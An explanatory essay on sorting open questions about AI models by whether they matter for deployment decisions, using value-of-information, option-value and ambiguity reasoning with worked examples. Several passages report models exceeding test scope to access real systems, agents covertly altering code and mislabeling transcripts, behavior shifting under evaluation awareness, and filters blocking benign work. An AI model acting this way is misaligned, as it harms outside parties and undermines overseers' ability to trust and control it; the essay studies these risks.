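# Sorting unknowns about AI behavior by whether they matter for catastrophe

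## What is still unknown about a model when deployment is decided?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, code or commands to other software. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new one before deploying it, but the tests always leave questions open. Most of these questions matter little, but a few concern whether the model could help someone kill thousands of people, or whether it behaves differently when nobody is checking. Developers can't answer every question before deployment, so someone has to decide which ones must be answered first.

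Developers sometimes release a model while saying they are less sure about its risks than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published when the company released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to increased uncertainty, after incidents in cybersecurity tests had come to light.

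### Why behavior is sampled and not specified

Training begins with a network of random numbers called weights. The network processes an enormous amount of text, and at each point it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. Later stages include fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of the answers it should give, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores.

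Developers write documents describing how they want a model to behave, and they train the model toward those descriptions, but nobody ever writes down what it will do in a given situation. Developers learn how closely its behavior matches the descriptions by observing the finished model.

A model's behavior also depends partly on chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A different token early in a long task can change how the rest of the work goes, so the same model with the same instructions may do a job properly on one attempt and botch it on the next.

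Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Anyone who looked only at some of the other 34 runs would have missed this behavior.

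If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the rate AISI saw, ten runs would all be clean about one time in ten. At a rate of one in 10,000, 43 runs would all be clean more than 99 percent of the time, but a million uses of the model would produce the misbehavior about a hundred times. Forty-three clean runs rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 7 percent.

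Even that assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives reasons to doubt this. Some behaviors appear only over time, when a model has long-running goals, conflicting instructions or tools to work with, and short tests may miss them. Broad trends in performance also don't always reveal which particular behavior will appear next.

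### Capability and propensity

A test can measure capability, which is what a model can do when someone pushes or helps it, or propensity, which is what it tends to do of its own accord in given conditions. The model showed both in the AISI runs, since it had the skill to act on real systems and went outside its task to do so.

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a failure proves little, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. For a propensity, one observation shows that the behavior occurs, but its frequency and triggers remain almost entirely unknown.

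Evidence that a model is unable to do something can temporarily substitute for evidence that it is not inclined to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, suggests addressing sabotage by AI systems with both assessments showing that models cannot commit irreversible sabotage, which would generally have to go unnoticed, and evidence that they have no propensity to deceive or sabotage users. Anthropic expects early versions of this argument to rely heavily on inability. As models become more capable, the evidence of inability weakens and the argument has to rely more on propensity, which is harder to measure.

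### From a behavior to a harm

A threat model describes how a model's behavior or use could lead to a specific harm, for instance how a chatbot's laboratory advice could help a novice release a known pathogen. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as refusal training, access limits, monitoring or security against theft of the weights. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

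*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is close to a safety case for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. It rates the risk that autonomous misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low, though not quite negligible. Two reviews were published with it, one by METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI's governance framework also provides for a written justification before deployment, which must include foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement is useful because it amounts to writing down which open questions the decision depends on.

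A *blocking unknown* is an open question that a developer must answer, or make harmless with safeguards, before deployment. A *tolerated unknown* is one that the developer leaves unresolved at deployment, with or without a plan to return to it. Neither term is standard.

### What deployment covers

Deployment can mean at least four things, the narrowest of which is internal use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, describes an unreleased "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company intends to use only internally.

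The next stages are limited release to chosen outsiders and then release to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains how Anthropic did both at once with a single underlying model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Everyone else got Fable 5, which redirects queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, on average in less than 5 percent of sessions.

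Finally, a developer can publish the model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. An uncertainty that is acceptable while a company's own engineers use the model under monitoring may therefore be unacceptable once the weights are public.

The law can define "deploy" more narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text of SB 53, California's 2025 statute on the developers of the largest models. The statute defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. Separate duties cover internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

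The wider sense of deployment, which includes internal use, is better for thinking about risk because harm can come well before a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an evaluation partner's environment had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the first three cases by scanning roughly 141,000 old transcripts, and the fourth in a batch that the scan had missed. None of these incidents happened in deployment, even in the wider sense, so some unknowns seem to need handling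 before the first test.

### What counts as catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold for catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for its most serious risks, sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

California's bar is far lower. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

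- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI now uses both thresholds, with the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in its governance framework and the higher threshold for its own purposes.

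In its scaling policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. It deliberately gives no number. The company says it is using the words in their plain sense and will deal with statutory definitions elsewhere.

These differences change which unknowns deserve attention. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property. That would be a catastrophe under California's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and readers could disagree about whether it met Anthropic's definition. California's definition would not cover fraud that took a little from each of a million people in separate incidents. Outsiders can check whether a harm meets a numerical threshold. A definition without numbers can cover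 harms that nobody knows how to measure, such as a lasting loss of control over later models, but it leaves the company to judge what qualifies.

### Ignorance of outcome and ignorance of behavior category

Someone who adopts an adult dog from a shelter can be fairly sure that it will chew something, without knowing whether it will chew a slipper or a table leg. This is *ignorance of outcome*, which means knowing what kind of behavior to expect but not which particular action or result will follow. The same owner may not know whether the dog bites children. This is *ignorance of behavior category*, which means not knowing whether a given kind of behavior is present at all. The term also covers kinds of behavior that the owner never thought to ask about, such as opening the garden gate.

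A coding agent, for example, writes and runs software with little supervision, and it will write some bugs. Nobody can predict which bugs or in which files, but software teams have long had the same uncertainty about human programmers. A different question is what kinds of behavior the agent has, including whether it ever hides its mistakes, such as by rewriting a failing test so that it passes and then reporting success.

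In high-stakes simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed frontier models, working as autonomous agents, covertly changing code and mislabeling transcripts to influence what happened downstream. The findings show that current models can behave this way, but because the settings were experimental, they don't establish how often a particular agent does so in an ordinary office, if at all.

This is a working distinction, and the same question can change sides depending on how finely we draw the categories. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the hacking incidents of 2026 to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, so with categories that broad, a break-in at an outside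 company was an unforeseen outcome of known behavior. But if the category is "breaks into real systems during a test", then before the scans it was a kind of behavior that Anthropic did not know its models had.

The distinction between new and known kinds of behavior stops working if the categories are so broad that no behavior counts as new (for example, if the only category is "misbehaves") or so narrow that every act does. A category is probably narrow enough when the same safeguards deal with everything in it, because splitting it further would then have little value of information, which is decision theorists' term for the expected improvement in a decision from answering a question first.

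Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its August 2026 assessment. It calls misalignment "known" if there is reason to think it likely exists, and "unknown" otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that "unknown" then covers both misalignment that might well exist and misalignment that there are good grounds to think doesn't exist. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to ignorance of behavior category, which also comes in degrees.

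### Some questions still open in late 2026

The following questions all concern recent Claude models, and they run roughly from harmless to grave.

- Which innocent requests will the public version block? Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to go on stopping some benign work.
- Which of the model's "new" scientific ideas are not new? Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 tends to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.
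- How much does evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, change its behavior? According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's reviewers linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but the company offered little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.
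- Are the models already speeding up AI research enough to call for stronger precautions? METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, yet finds it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold.
- Could a model replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a novel biological weapon? Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not, and held that judgment "with some uncertainty".
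- Does a model have some dangerous disposition that shows itself only in circumstances no test has reproduced? Among the limitations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the possibility that misalignment of this kind is harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

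## When does an unknown matter to the decision?

In decision theory, an unknown matters to a decision if at least one possible answer would change what the decision maker should do. If a developer should do the same thing whatever the answer is, it doesn't need to answer the question before deployment, however grave the question sounds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilizational catastrophe, applies much the same standard to tests of AI models, arguing that their value depends on whether the findings influence deployment decisions and safeguards.

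### What an answer is worth

If an answer helps only by improving a choice, we can measure its worth by how much better the choice becomes. In their lecture notes, van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006), in *Value of Information*, use the figure of a clairvoyant expert, who is always right. Suppose a developer can consult one before deciding whether to deploy. The most that the consultation can be worth, on average, is the *expected value of perfect information*, or EVPI:

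EVPI = E[max*ₐ* *U*(*a*, *θ*)] − max*ₐ* E[*U*(*a*, *θ*)]

Here *a* is an option, *θ* is the unknown answer, *U* is the value of taking that option when that answer is true, and E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the developer learns the answer and then picks the best option. In the second, it has to pick an option without knowing the answer. EVPI is never negative, because the developer can always ignore the answer, and it is zero when a single option is best under every possible answer.

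Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa developed the idea around 1960, and Ronald Howard developed it further from 1966. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces one measure of it, the rise in expected utility, to Raiffa and Schlaifer, and another, the most one should pay for the answer, to Howard. The two measures agree when every unit gained or lost counts the same, as in the example below.

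### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deploying a model is worth 100 units and a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm. The developer thinks there is a 0.05 probability that the model has a particular dangerous capability. If it does, deployment causes a catastrophe with probability 0.01; otherwise there is no such risk. Safeguards reduce the value of deployment by 30 units and divide the chance of catastrophe by 100.

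Deploying the model without safeguards is worth 100 − (0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000,000) = −400. Deploying it with safeguards is worth 100 − 30 − (0.05 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000) = 65. Withholding it is worth 0.

| Option | If the capability is absent | If the capability is present | If nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy bare | 100 | −9,900 | −400 |
| Deploy with safeguards | 70 | −30 | 65 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

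Without knowing whether the capability is present, the developer should deploy with safeguards, which has an expected value of 65. Suppose it could find out for certain. If the capability is absent, the developer deploys without safeguards and gets 100. If the capability is present, it withholds the model and gets 0, because even deployment with safeguards would have an expected value of −30. The expected value with the answer is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95, so the answer is worth 95 − 65 = 30 units. The developer should give up at most 30 units to get it, including any loss from delay.

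Most of those 30 units come from avoiding unnecessary safeguards, not from preventing a catastrophe. The capability is absent in 95 percent of cases, and skipping the safeguards in those cases contributes 28.5 units on average. The other 1.5 come from withholding a dangerous model that the developer would otherwise have deployed with safeguards.

This clairvoyant reveals whether the capability is present but not whether it would lead to catastrophe. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses the term *expected value of partial perfect information* for the value of learning one quantity while others stay uncertain. A clairvoyant who could also foresee whether a bare deployment would end in catastrophe would be worth about 35 units. With these numbers, learning the behavior category is worth 30 units, and learning the outcome as well adds only about 5.

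Suppose instead that the developer doesn't know whether the model will be worth 80 units to its users or 120, with even odds. Safeguarded deployment is worth either 45 or 85, while bare deployment is worth less than −350 in both cases. The developer should deploy with safeguards either way, so learning the answer wouldn't improve this decision, even though the payoff differs by 40 units. The same is true of questions of mere curiosity, such as why a model overuses a certain word, and of which bug a coding agent will write next, if the same code review would catch any of them.

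### Tests that are sometimes wrong

Real tests are sometimes wrong, so a result shifts the probabilities without settling the question. The *expected value of sample information* is how much seeing the result improves the decision on average. To calculate it, the developer works out how likely each result is, updates its probability that the model has the capability after each one, and picks the best option each time.

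In the example, deploying without safeguards is best when the probability of the capability is below about 0.3 percent, withholding is best when it is above 70 percent, and deploying with safeguards is best in between. The probability starts at 5 percent, so a test is useful only if some result could move it past one of those two thresholds.

Suppose a test detects the capability 90 percent of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it is absent. A clean result lowers the probability from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, and an alarm raises it to about 32 percent. Neither probability crosses a limit, so the developer should deploy with safeguards whatever the test shows. The test is therefore worth nothing here, even though a perfect answer would be worth 30 units.

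If the test detects the capability 99 percent of the time, with the same rate of false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.06 percent. That is low enough to deploy without safeguards, and the test is worth about 21 units. The developer would still have to show that the test is that sensitive, which is hard when the dangerous behavior is rare.

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease for deciding when to test. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them, where the result can change the treatment enough to justify the test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the thresholds depend on the test's accuracy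 and on the benefits and harms of treatment.

The value of resolving an unknown also depends on how long it takes. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, compared two hypothetical toxicity tests for a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. One took a year and cost $5,000. The other gave a more precise answer but took five years and cost $5 million. In a scenario with little prior knowledge and a fatal health effect, the slower test would have been worth more if both had given results immediately, at about $36.7 billion against $31.4 billion. Once they counted the delay, the quicker test was worth more, at $28.9 billion against $23.1 billion.

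The comparison only partly applies to AI. People go on breathing or eating a chemical while the regulator waits, whereas an undeployed model doesn't harm the public. But while its release is delayed, the public goes without its benefits, which may include protection against other dangerous models. The comparison fits much better for a model already in use.

Hagiwara and colleagues also modeled a regulator who acts only when confident that a risk lies above or below a fixed target. In the same scenario, the quick test gave this regulator enough confidence to act on about 6 percent of chemicals, and the slow test did so for about 19 percent. A regulator who weighed expected costs and benefits could always decide, though the decision might be wrong.

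A developer with a fixed limit on risk can make decisions despite unknowns by acting on its best estimate. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer doesn't deploy an AI assistant if it estimates that the risk is above a threshold. After deployment, it keeps looking for flaws in the safeguards, and it fixes them or restricts access before the estimate crosses the threshold. Under this rule, a question matters if its answer could raise the estimate above the threshold.

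### Making a question harmless without answering it

Suppose now that no safeguards exist. The developer can either deploy, with an expected value of −400, or withhold, with a value of 0. Without an answer, it should withhold. A perfect answer would raise its expected value to 95, as before, so the answer is now worth 95 units, more than three times its value when safeguards were available.

If finding the answer costs 50 units, a developer without safeguards should find it before deploying, because the answer is worth 95 units to that developer. This makes the question a blocking unknown. A developer with safeguards should deploy without the answer, which would be worth only 30 units. The safeguards make the question a tolerated unknown, even though the developer knows no more about the model.

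Doctors also need different levels of certainty for different treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is very toxic, so doctors want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving it. Safeguards that are cheap and do little damage to ordinary use are like the malaria treatment, and a developer can apply them on a modest suspicion.

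However, the decision now depends on how well the safeguards work. In the example, they must cut the risk at least sevenfold for safeguarded deployment to beat withholding. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they do nothing, perhaps because users find a reliable way around them. The value of safeguarded deployment then falls from 65 to 15.5, and finding out beforehand whether the safeguards hold is worth 43. The value of learning whether the model has the capability rises from 30 to 79.5, which again exceeds the 50 it costs to find out. So a modest doubt about the safeguards is enough to make the original question blocking again.

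### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far the developer has decided only once, but in practice it can often wait and decide later. Waiting is worth more if a mistake would be permanent. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the economist Claude Henry showed this for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A society that preserves a valley can still flood it for a reservoir later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it.

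The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Many economists call it option value. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Without a chance to learn, the decision-maker would face the same uncertainty after waiting.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, with two periods. The decision maker can develop the land now or wait until the second period, by which time the uncertainty has gone. If *B*(1, *θ*) is the second-period benefit with development and *B*(0, *θ*) the benefit without it, then:

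Option value = E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]}

This is the EVPI formula again, applied to the second period. Fisher therefore describes option value as the value of information given that the decision maker held off in the first period. The condition is needed because learning what the valley was worth doesn't help someone who has already flooded it.

Releasing model weights fits this pattern. Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or in a year, and cares about the next two years. A published model brings 100 units of benefit a year, but has a 0.05 probability of enabling misuse that does 1,200 units of harm a year, so its expected value is 100 − 60 = 40 a year. By the end of the first year, research elsewhere will have shown whether the misuse is possible.

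Publishing now is worth 40 + 40 = 80. If the developer waits, it gets nothing in the first year, but in the second it can choose to publish only if the model has proved harmless. That is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95, so it should wait. A developer that ignored what it would learn by waiting would value waiting at only 40, the second year's average, and would publish at once. The option value is the difference between these two values of waiting, 95 − 40 = 55.

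Suppose instead that the developer keeps the weights and offers the model through its own servers, with the same benefits and risks. It gets 40 in the first year. It can then withdraw the model if the misuse turns out to be possible, so the second year is worth 95. Deploying now is worth 135, and waiting is still worth 95. So the developer should offer the model now and withhold the weights for a year.

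This assumes that withdrawing the model stops the harm. If a hosted model helps someone release a pathogen, the pathogen keeps spreading after the company switches the model off. Being able to reverse a deployment helps most with harms that build up gradually and does little about a catastrophe that could happen on the first day.

Irreversibility alone is also no reason to refuse a step. An irreversible step can still be the best one, even when more information is coming, if its benefits are large enough. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defend Arrow and Fisher against the charge of overlooking this. But Fisher and Hanemann do show that a decision maker who ignores later information will understate the case for waiting.

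Waiting also preserves a choice only if nobody else makes it first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of open weights when some people can get a comparable model elsewhere. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years, so withholding the weights delays defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to stop. That doesn't make release the better policy, because release also helps less skilled attackers, and nobody can recall copied weights. But a developer that expects a rival to publish an equivalent model next month has much less to gain from waiting a year.

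### Learning by waiting and learning by release

In the example with the weights, the information arrived whether or not the developer published anything. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal uses of a plant without anyone clearing the forest where it grows. In *dependent learning*, only the act itself produces the information, as when an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If only publication could reveal the misuse, the developer would learn nothing by waiting. Waiting would then be worth 40, and publishing now would be worth 80.

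Economists who write about AI disagree about how fast to adopt it largely because they assume different kinds of learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the risks over time, and they conclude that adoption should be gradual. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that society learns about harms only through use. Fast adoption can then be right if it is reversible, even with an expected loss in the first period.

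Suppose a technology brings 100 units per period and has a 10 percent chance of also doing 1,200 units of damage. The first period is worth −20 on average. If full adoption reveals whether the damage is real, society can drop the technology if it is and keep it if it isn't, so the second period is worth 90 on average. But Gans finds that caution is again warranted when adoption is irreversible, because society may have to live with the damage it discovers.

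Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, leans toward dependent learning. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes him as believing that the only way to address the risks properly is to "ship product and learn". That is reasonable for fraud or bad medical advice, where the first cases are small and a company can respond to them, but it is a bad way to find out whether a model can help someone start a pandemic. A developer can also learn a good deal about that danger from laboratory tests, without releasing the model.

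A regulator who is unsure about an AI system can compromise by limiting its release. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that the regulator should first require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to decide between full release and withdrawal. Their example is Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator who can learn both by waiting and by scaling up, but who cannot reverse scaling up. In their model, the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator revises as information comes in. A company that hosts its model can expand access step by step under such a cap, but once it publishes the weights, it can no longer control the pace.

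### How far to trust rough numbers

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the numbers this method needs. It requires a probability for each answer and a figure for each loss, and experts may disagree about both by factors of ten or more. It also requires a complete list of possibilities, because the expected loss leaves out any kind of behavior that nobody has thought of.

The size assigned to a loss can decide the result. Hagiwara and colleagues valued a human life at $8.8 million, and they warn that such choices can strongly influence the outcome. In Commey's model, each of four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, is best for some combination of inputs, and how often each is best depends heavily on the ranges the modeler allows. In the worked example, safeguarded deployment is the best choice as long as the loss from a catastrophe is between about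 60,600 and 14 million units. For someone who thinks human extinction would be a thousand times worse than the 1,000,000 units assumed there, withholding the model is the best choice, and the answer is worth 95 units instead of 30.

Rough numbers are still worth using. A developer who deploys a model without estimating anything is acting as if the expected harm were smaller than the benefit, and others can't check that judgment because it isn't written down. The best choice also often stays the same even if the estimates are far off. In the example, deployment with safeguards is best for any probability of the capability between 0.3 and 70 percent, and the answer is worth 30 units throughout that range.

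The arithmetic can also show which disagreements are worth pursuing. Suppose one engineer puts the probability of the capability at 1 percent and another puts it at 50 percent. If the safeguards cut the risk a hundredfold, both should deploy with safeguards. If the safeguards cut it only twentyfold, the first engineer should still deploy, but the second should not. They would do well to find out how strong the safeguards are before spending more on tests for the capability.

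## Why is an unknown kind of behavior harder to accept than an unknown outcome?

A company that hires a delivery driver doesn't know which parking tickets the driver will get, but it can hire the driver anyway because it knows roughly the most the tickets could cost in a year. If the driver turned out to be selling customers' addresses to burglars, the company's estimate for tickets wouldn't help it estimate the damage.

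### A limit on the loss

Suppose that deploying a model brings a benefit *B*, and that a known kind of behavior can lead to various outcomes *x*, each with a loss ℓ(*x*). If no loss in the category is greater than *L*, then whatever the probabilities of the outcomes are:

Expected value = *B* − E[ℓ(*x*)] ≥ *B* − *L*

If *B* is greater than *L*, deploying is better than withholding, which is worth 0. The developer doesn't need to predict the outcome or even know the probabilities. For example, suppose a coding agent is worth 70 units to a company, and its bugs can do at most 20 units of damage because reviewers check the code and engineers can restore everything from backups. Deploying the agent is worth at least 50 units, whichever bugs it writes.

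Knowing the category of a behavior tells the developer what its safeguards should detect, even when it doesn't usefully limit the possible loss. Help with making a pathogen, for example, is a familiar category with an enormous possible loss. In the worked example of the previous section, safeguards made a catastrophe a hundred times less likely because they targeted a capability the developer had identified. A filter for questions about pathogens may do nothing about a behavior nobody has thought of.

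With an unknown kind of behavior, the developer has no useful limit *L* on the loss and no idea how well its safeguards will work. Some limit may still exist, since we can treat even human extinction as a finite loss, but a limit of a million units is too high to be useful when the benefit is 100 units.

### Predicting the result without the moves

People can also be confident about a result without predicting the actions that lead to it, if they know what someone is trying to do. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that the two of them will reach the airport. To predict this, the visitor only needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the city.

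Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as it did. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all its moves, but they knew that it would try to win.

The entry then describes a hypothetical second program, RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to play far better. If Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So a forecast of single actions can be well calibrated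 and still leave out the most important thing the observer knows, which in this case is how well each program is likely to play.

Neither the visitor in the car nor Deep Blue's opponent can predict the next move, but the visitor can expect to catch a flight and the opponent can expect to lose. If a very capable model were pursuing a harmful goal, the developer's inability to guess its method would not be reassuring. Deep Blue's programmers chose what their program would aim for, whereas the developers of a language model have to infer its aims from tests. Not knowing whether the model has a goal they didn't intend leaves them unsure what kind of behavior to expect and how to interpret every surprising action.

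Arbital adds an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best possible play. For example, no machine can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child. Limiting a model's tools and access makes its situation a little more like that game, though most useful work needs a less restricted domain.

### How small the chance would have to be

In the worked example, safeguarded deployment was worth 65 units, but the developer had considered only one danger. Let *r* be the chance that deployment leads to a catastrophe through some behavior that is not on the developer's list and that the safeguards miss. A catastrophe costs 1,000,000 units, as before, so safeguarded deployment is now worth:

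65 − 1,000,000*r*

This reaches zero at *r* = 0.000065, or about one in 15,400. Above that, the developer should withhold the model.

With safeguards in place, the listed capability leaves a 0.000005 chance of catastrophe. The break-even value of *r* is thirteen times as large, but the developer knows *r* much less well. Eliminating the listed danger would add only 5 units to the value of deployment, while an *r* of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000 would turn a gain of 55 units into a loss of 35.

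Sampling alone can't show that *r* is low enough. Suppose people will use the model a million times, and one instance of the unlisted behavior would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The behavior would then have to occur in fewer than about 6.5 of every 100 billion uses. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need about 46 billion test runs that resemble real use, with no instance of the behavior. The developer therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as the record of earlier models and the limits on what the current model can access. A developer that publishes an estimate for unlisted pathways is in effect publishing its *r*.

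### Deciding without a firm probability

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, to which people can attach numerical probabilities, from uncertainty, to which they can't. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that this distinction matters to how people behave, which many had doubted. His best-known example uses an urn.

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable. The second pair of bets only adds yellow to each side, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that black is more probable. Ellsberg held that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that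 reasonable people make them.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule that accounts for them. The decision maker keeps a whole set *C* of probability distributions, works out the expected value of each option under every one, and judges the option by the lowest:

*V*(*a*) = min*ₚ* E*ₚ*[*U*(*a*, *θ*)], for *p* in *C*

In the urn, red is a better bet than black because the chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of black could be as low as zero. Likewise, "black or yellow" is a better bet than "red or yellow" because its chance is exactly two thirds, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as one third. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility* because it picks the option with the highest minimum.

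Suppose the developer thinks that *r* could reasonably be anything from 0.00001 to 0.0002. A Bayesian, who assigns a probability to each possibility, might give 90 percent to the lower figure and 10 percent to the higher one, for an average of 0.000029. The Bayesian needs only this average, because the value of deployment falls in a straight line as *r* rises.

| Way of choosing *r* | *r* used | Safeguarded deployment | Decision |
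|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 0.000029 | 36 | Deploy |
| Maxmin | 0.0002 | −135 | Withhold |

The two methods disagree whenever the break-even point lies between the average and the highest value in the set. They also respond to different evidence. If new research halves the probability the Bayesian gives the higher figure, the value of deployment rises from 36 to about 45, but the maxmin developer still withholds because 0.0002 remains in the set. If the research instead shows that *r* can't be above 0.00006, the maxmin developer deploys, with a worst case of 5 units.

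*Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs maxmin with a stricter standard from the economist Truman Bewley, under which one option ranks above another only if it is at least as good under every distribution in the set. That standard gives no ranking here, because deployment is better at one end of the range and withholding at the other.

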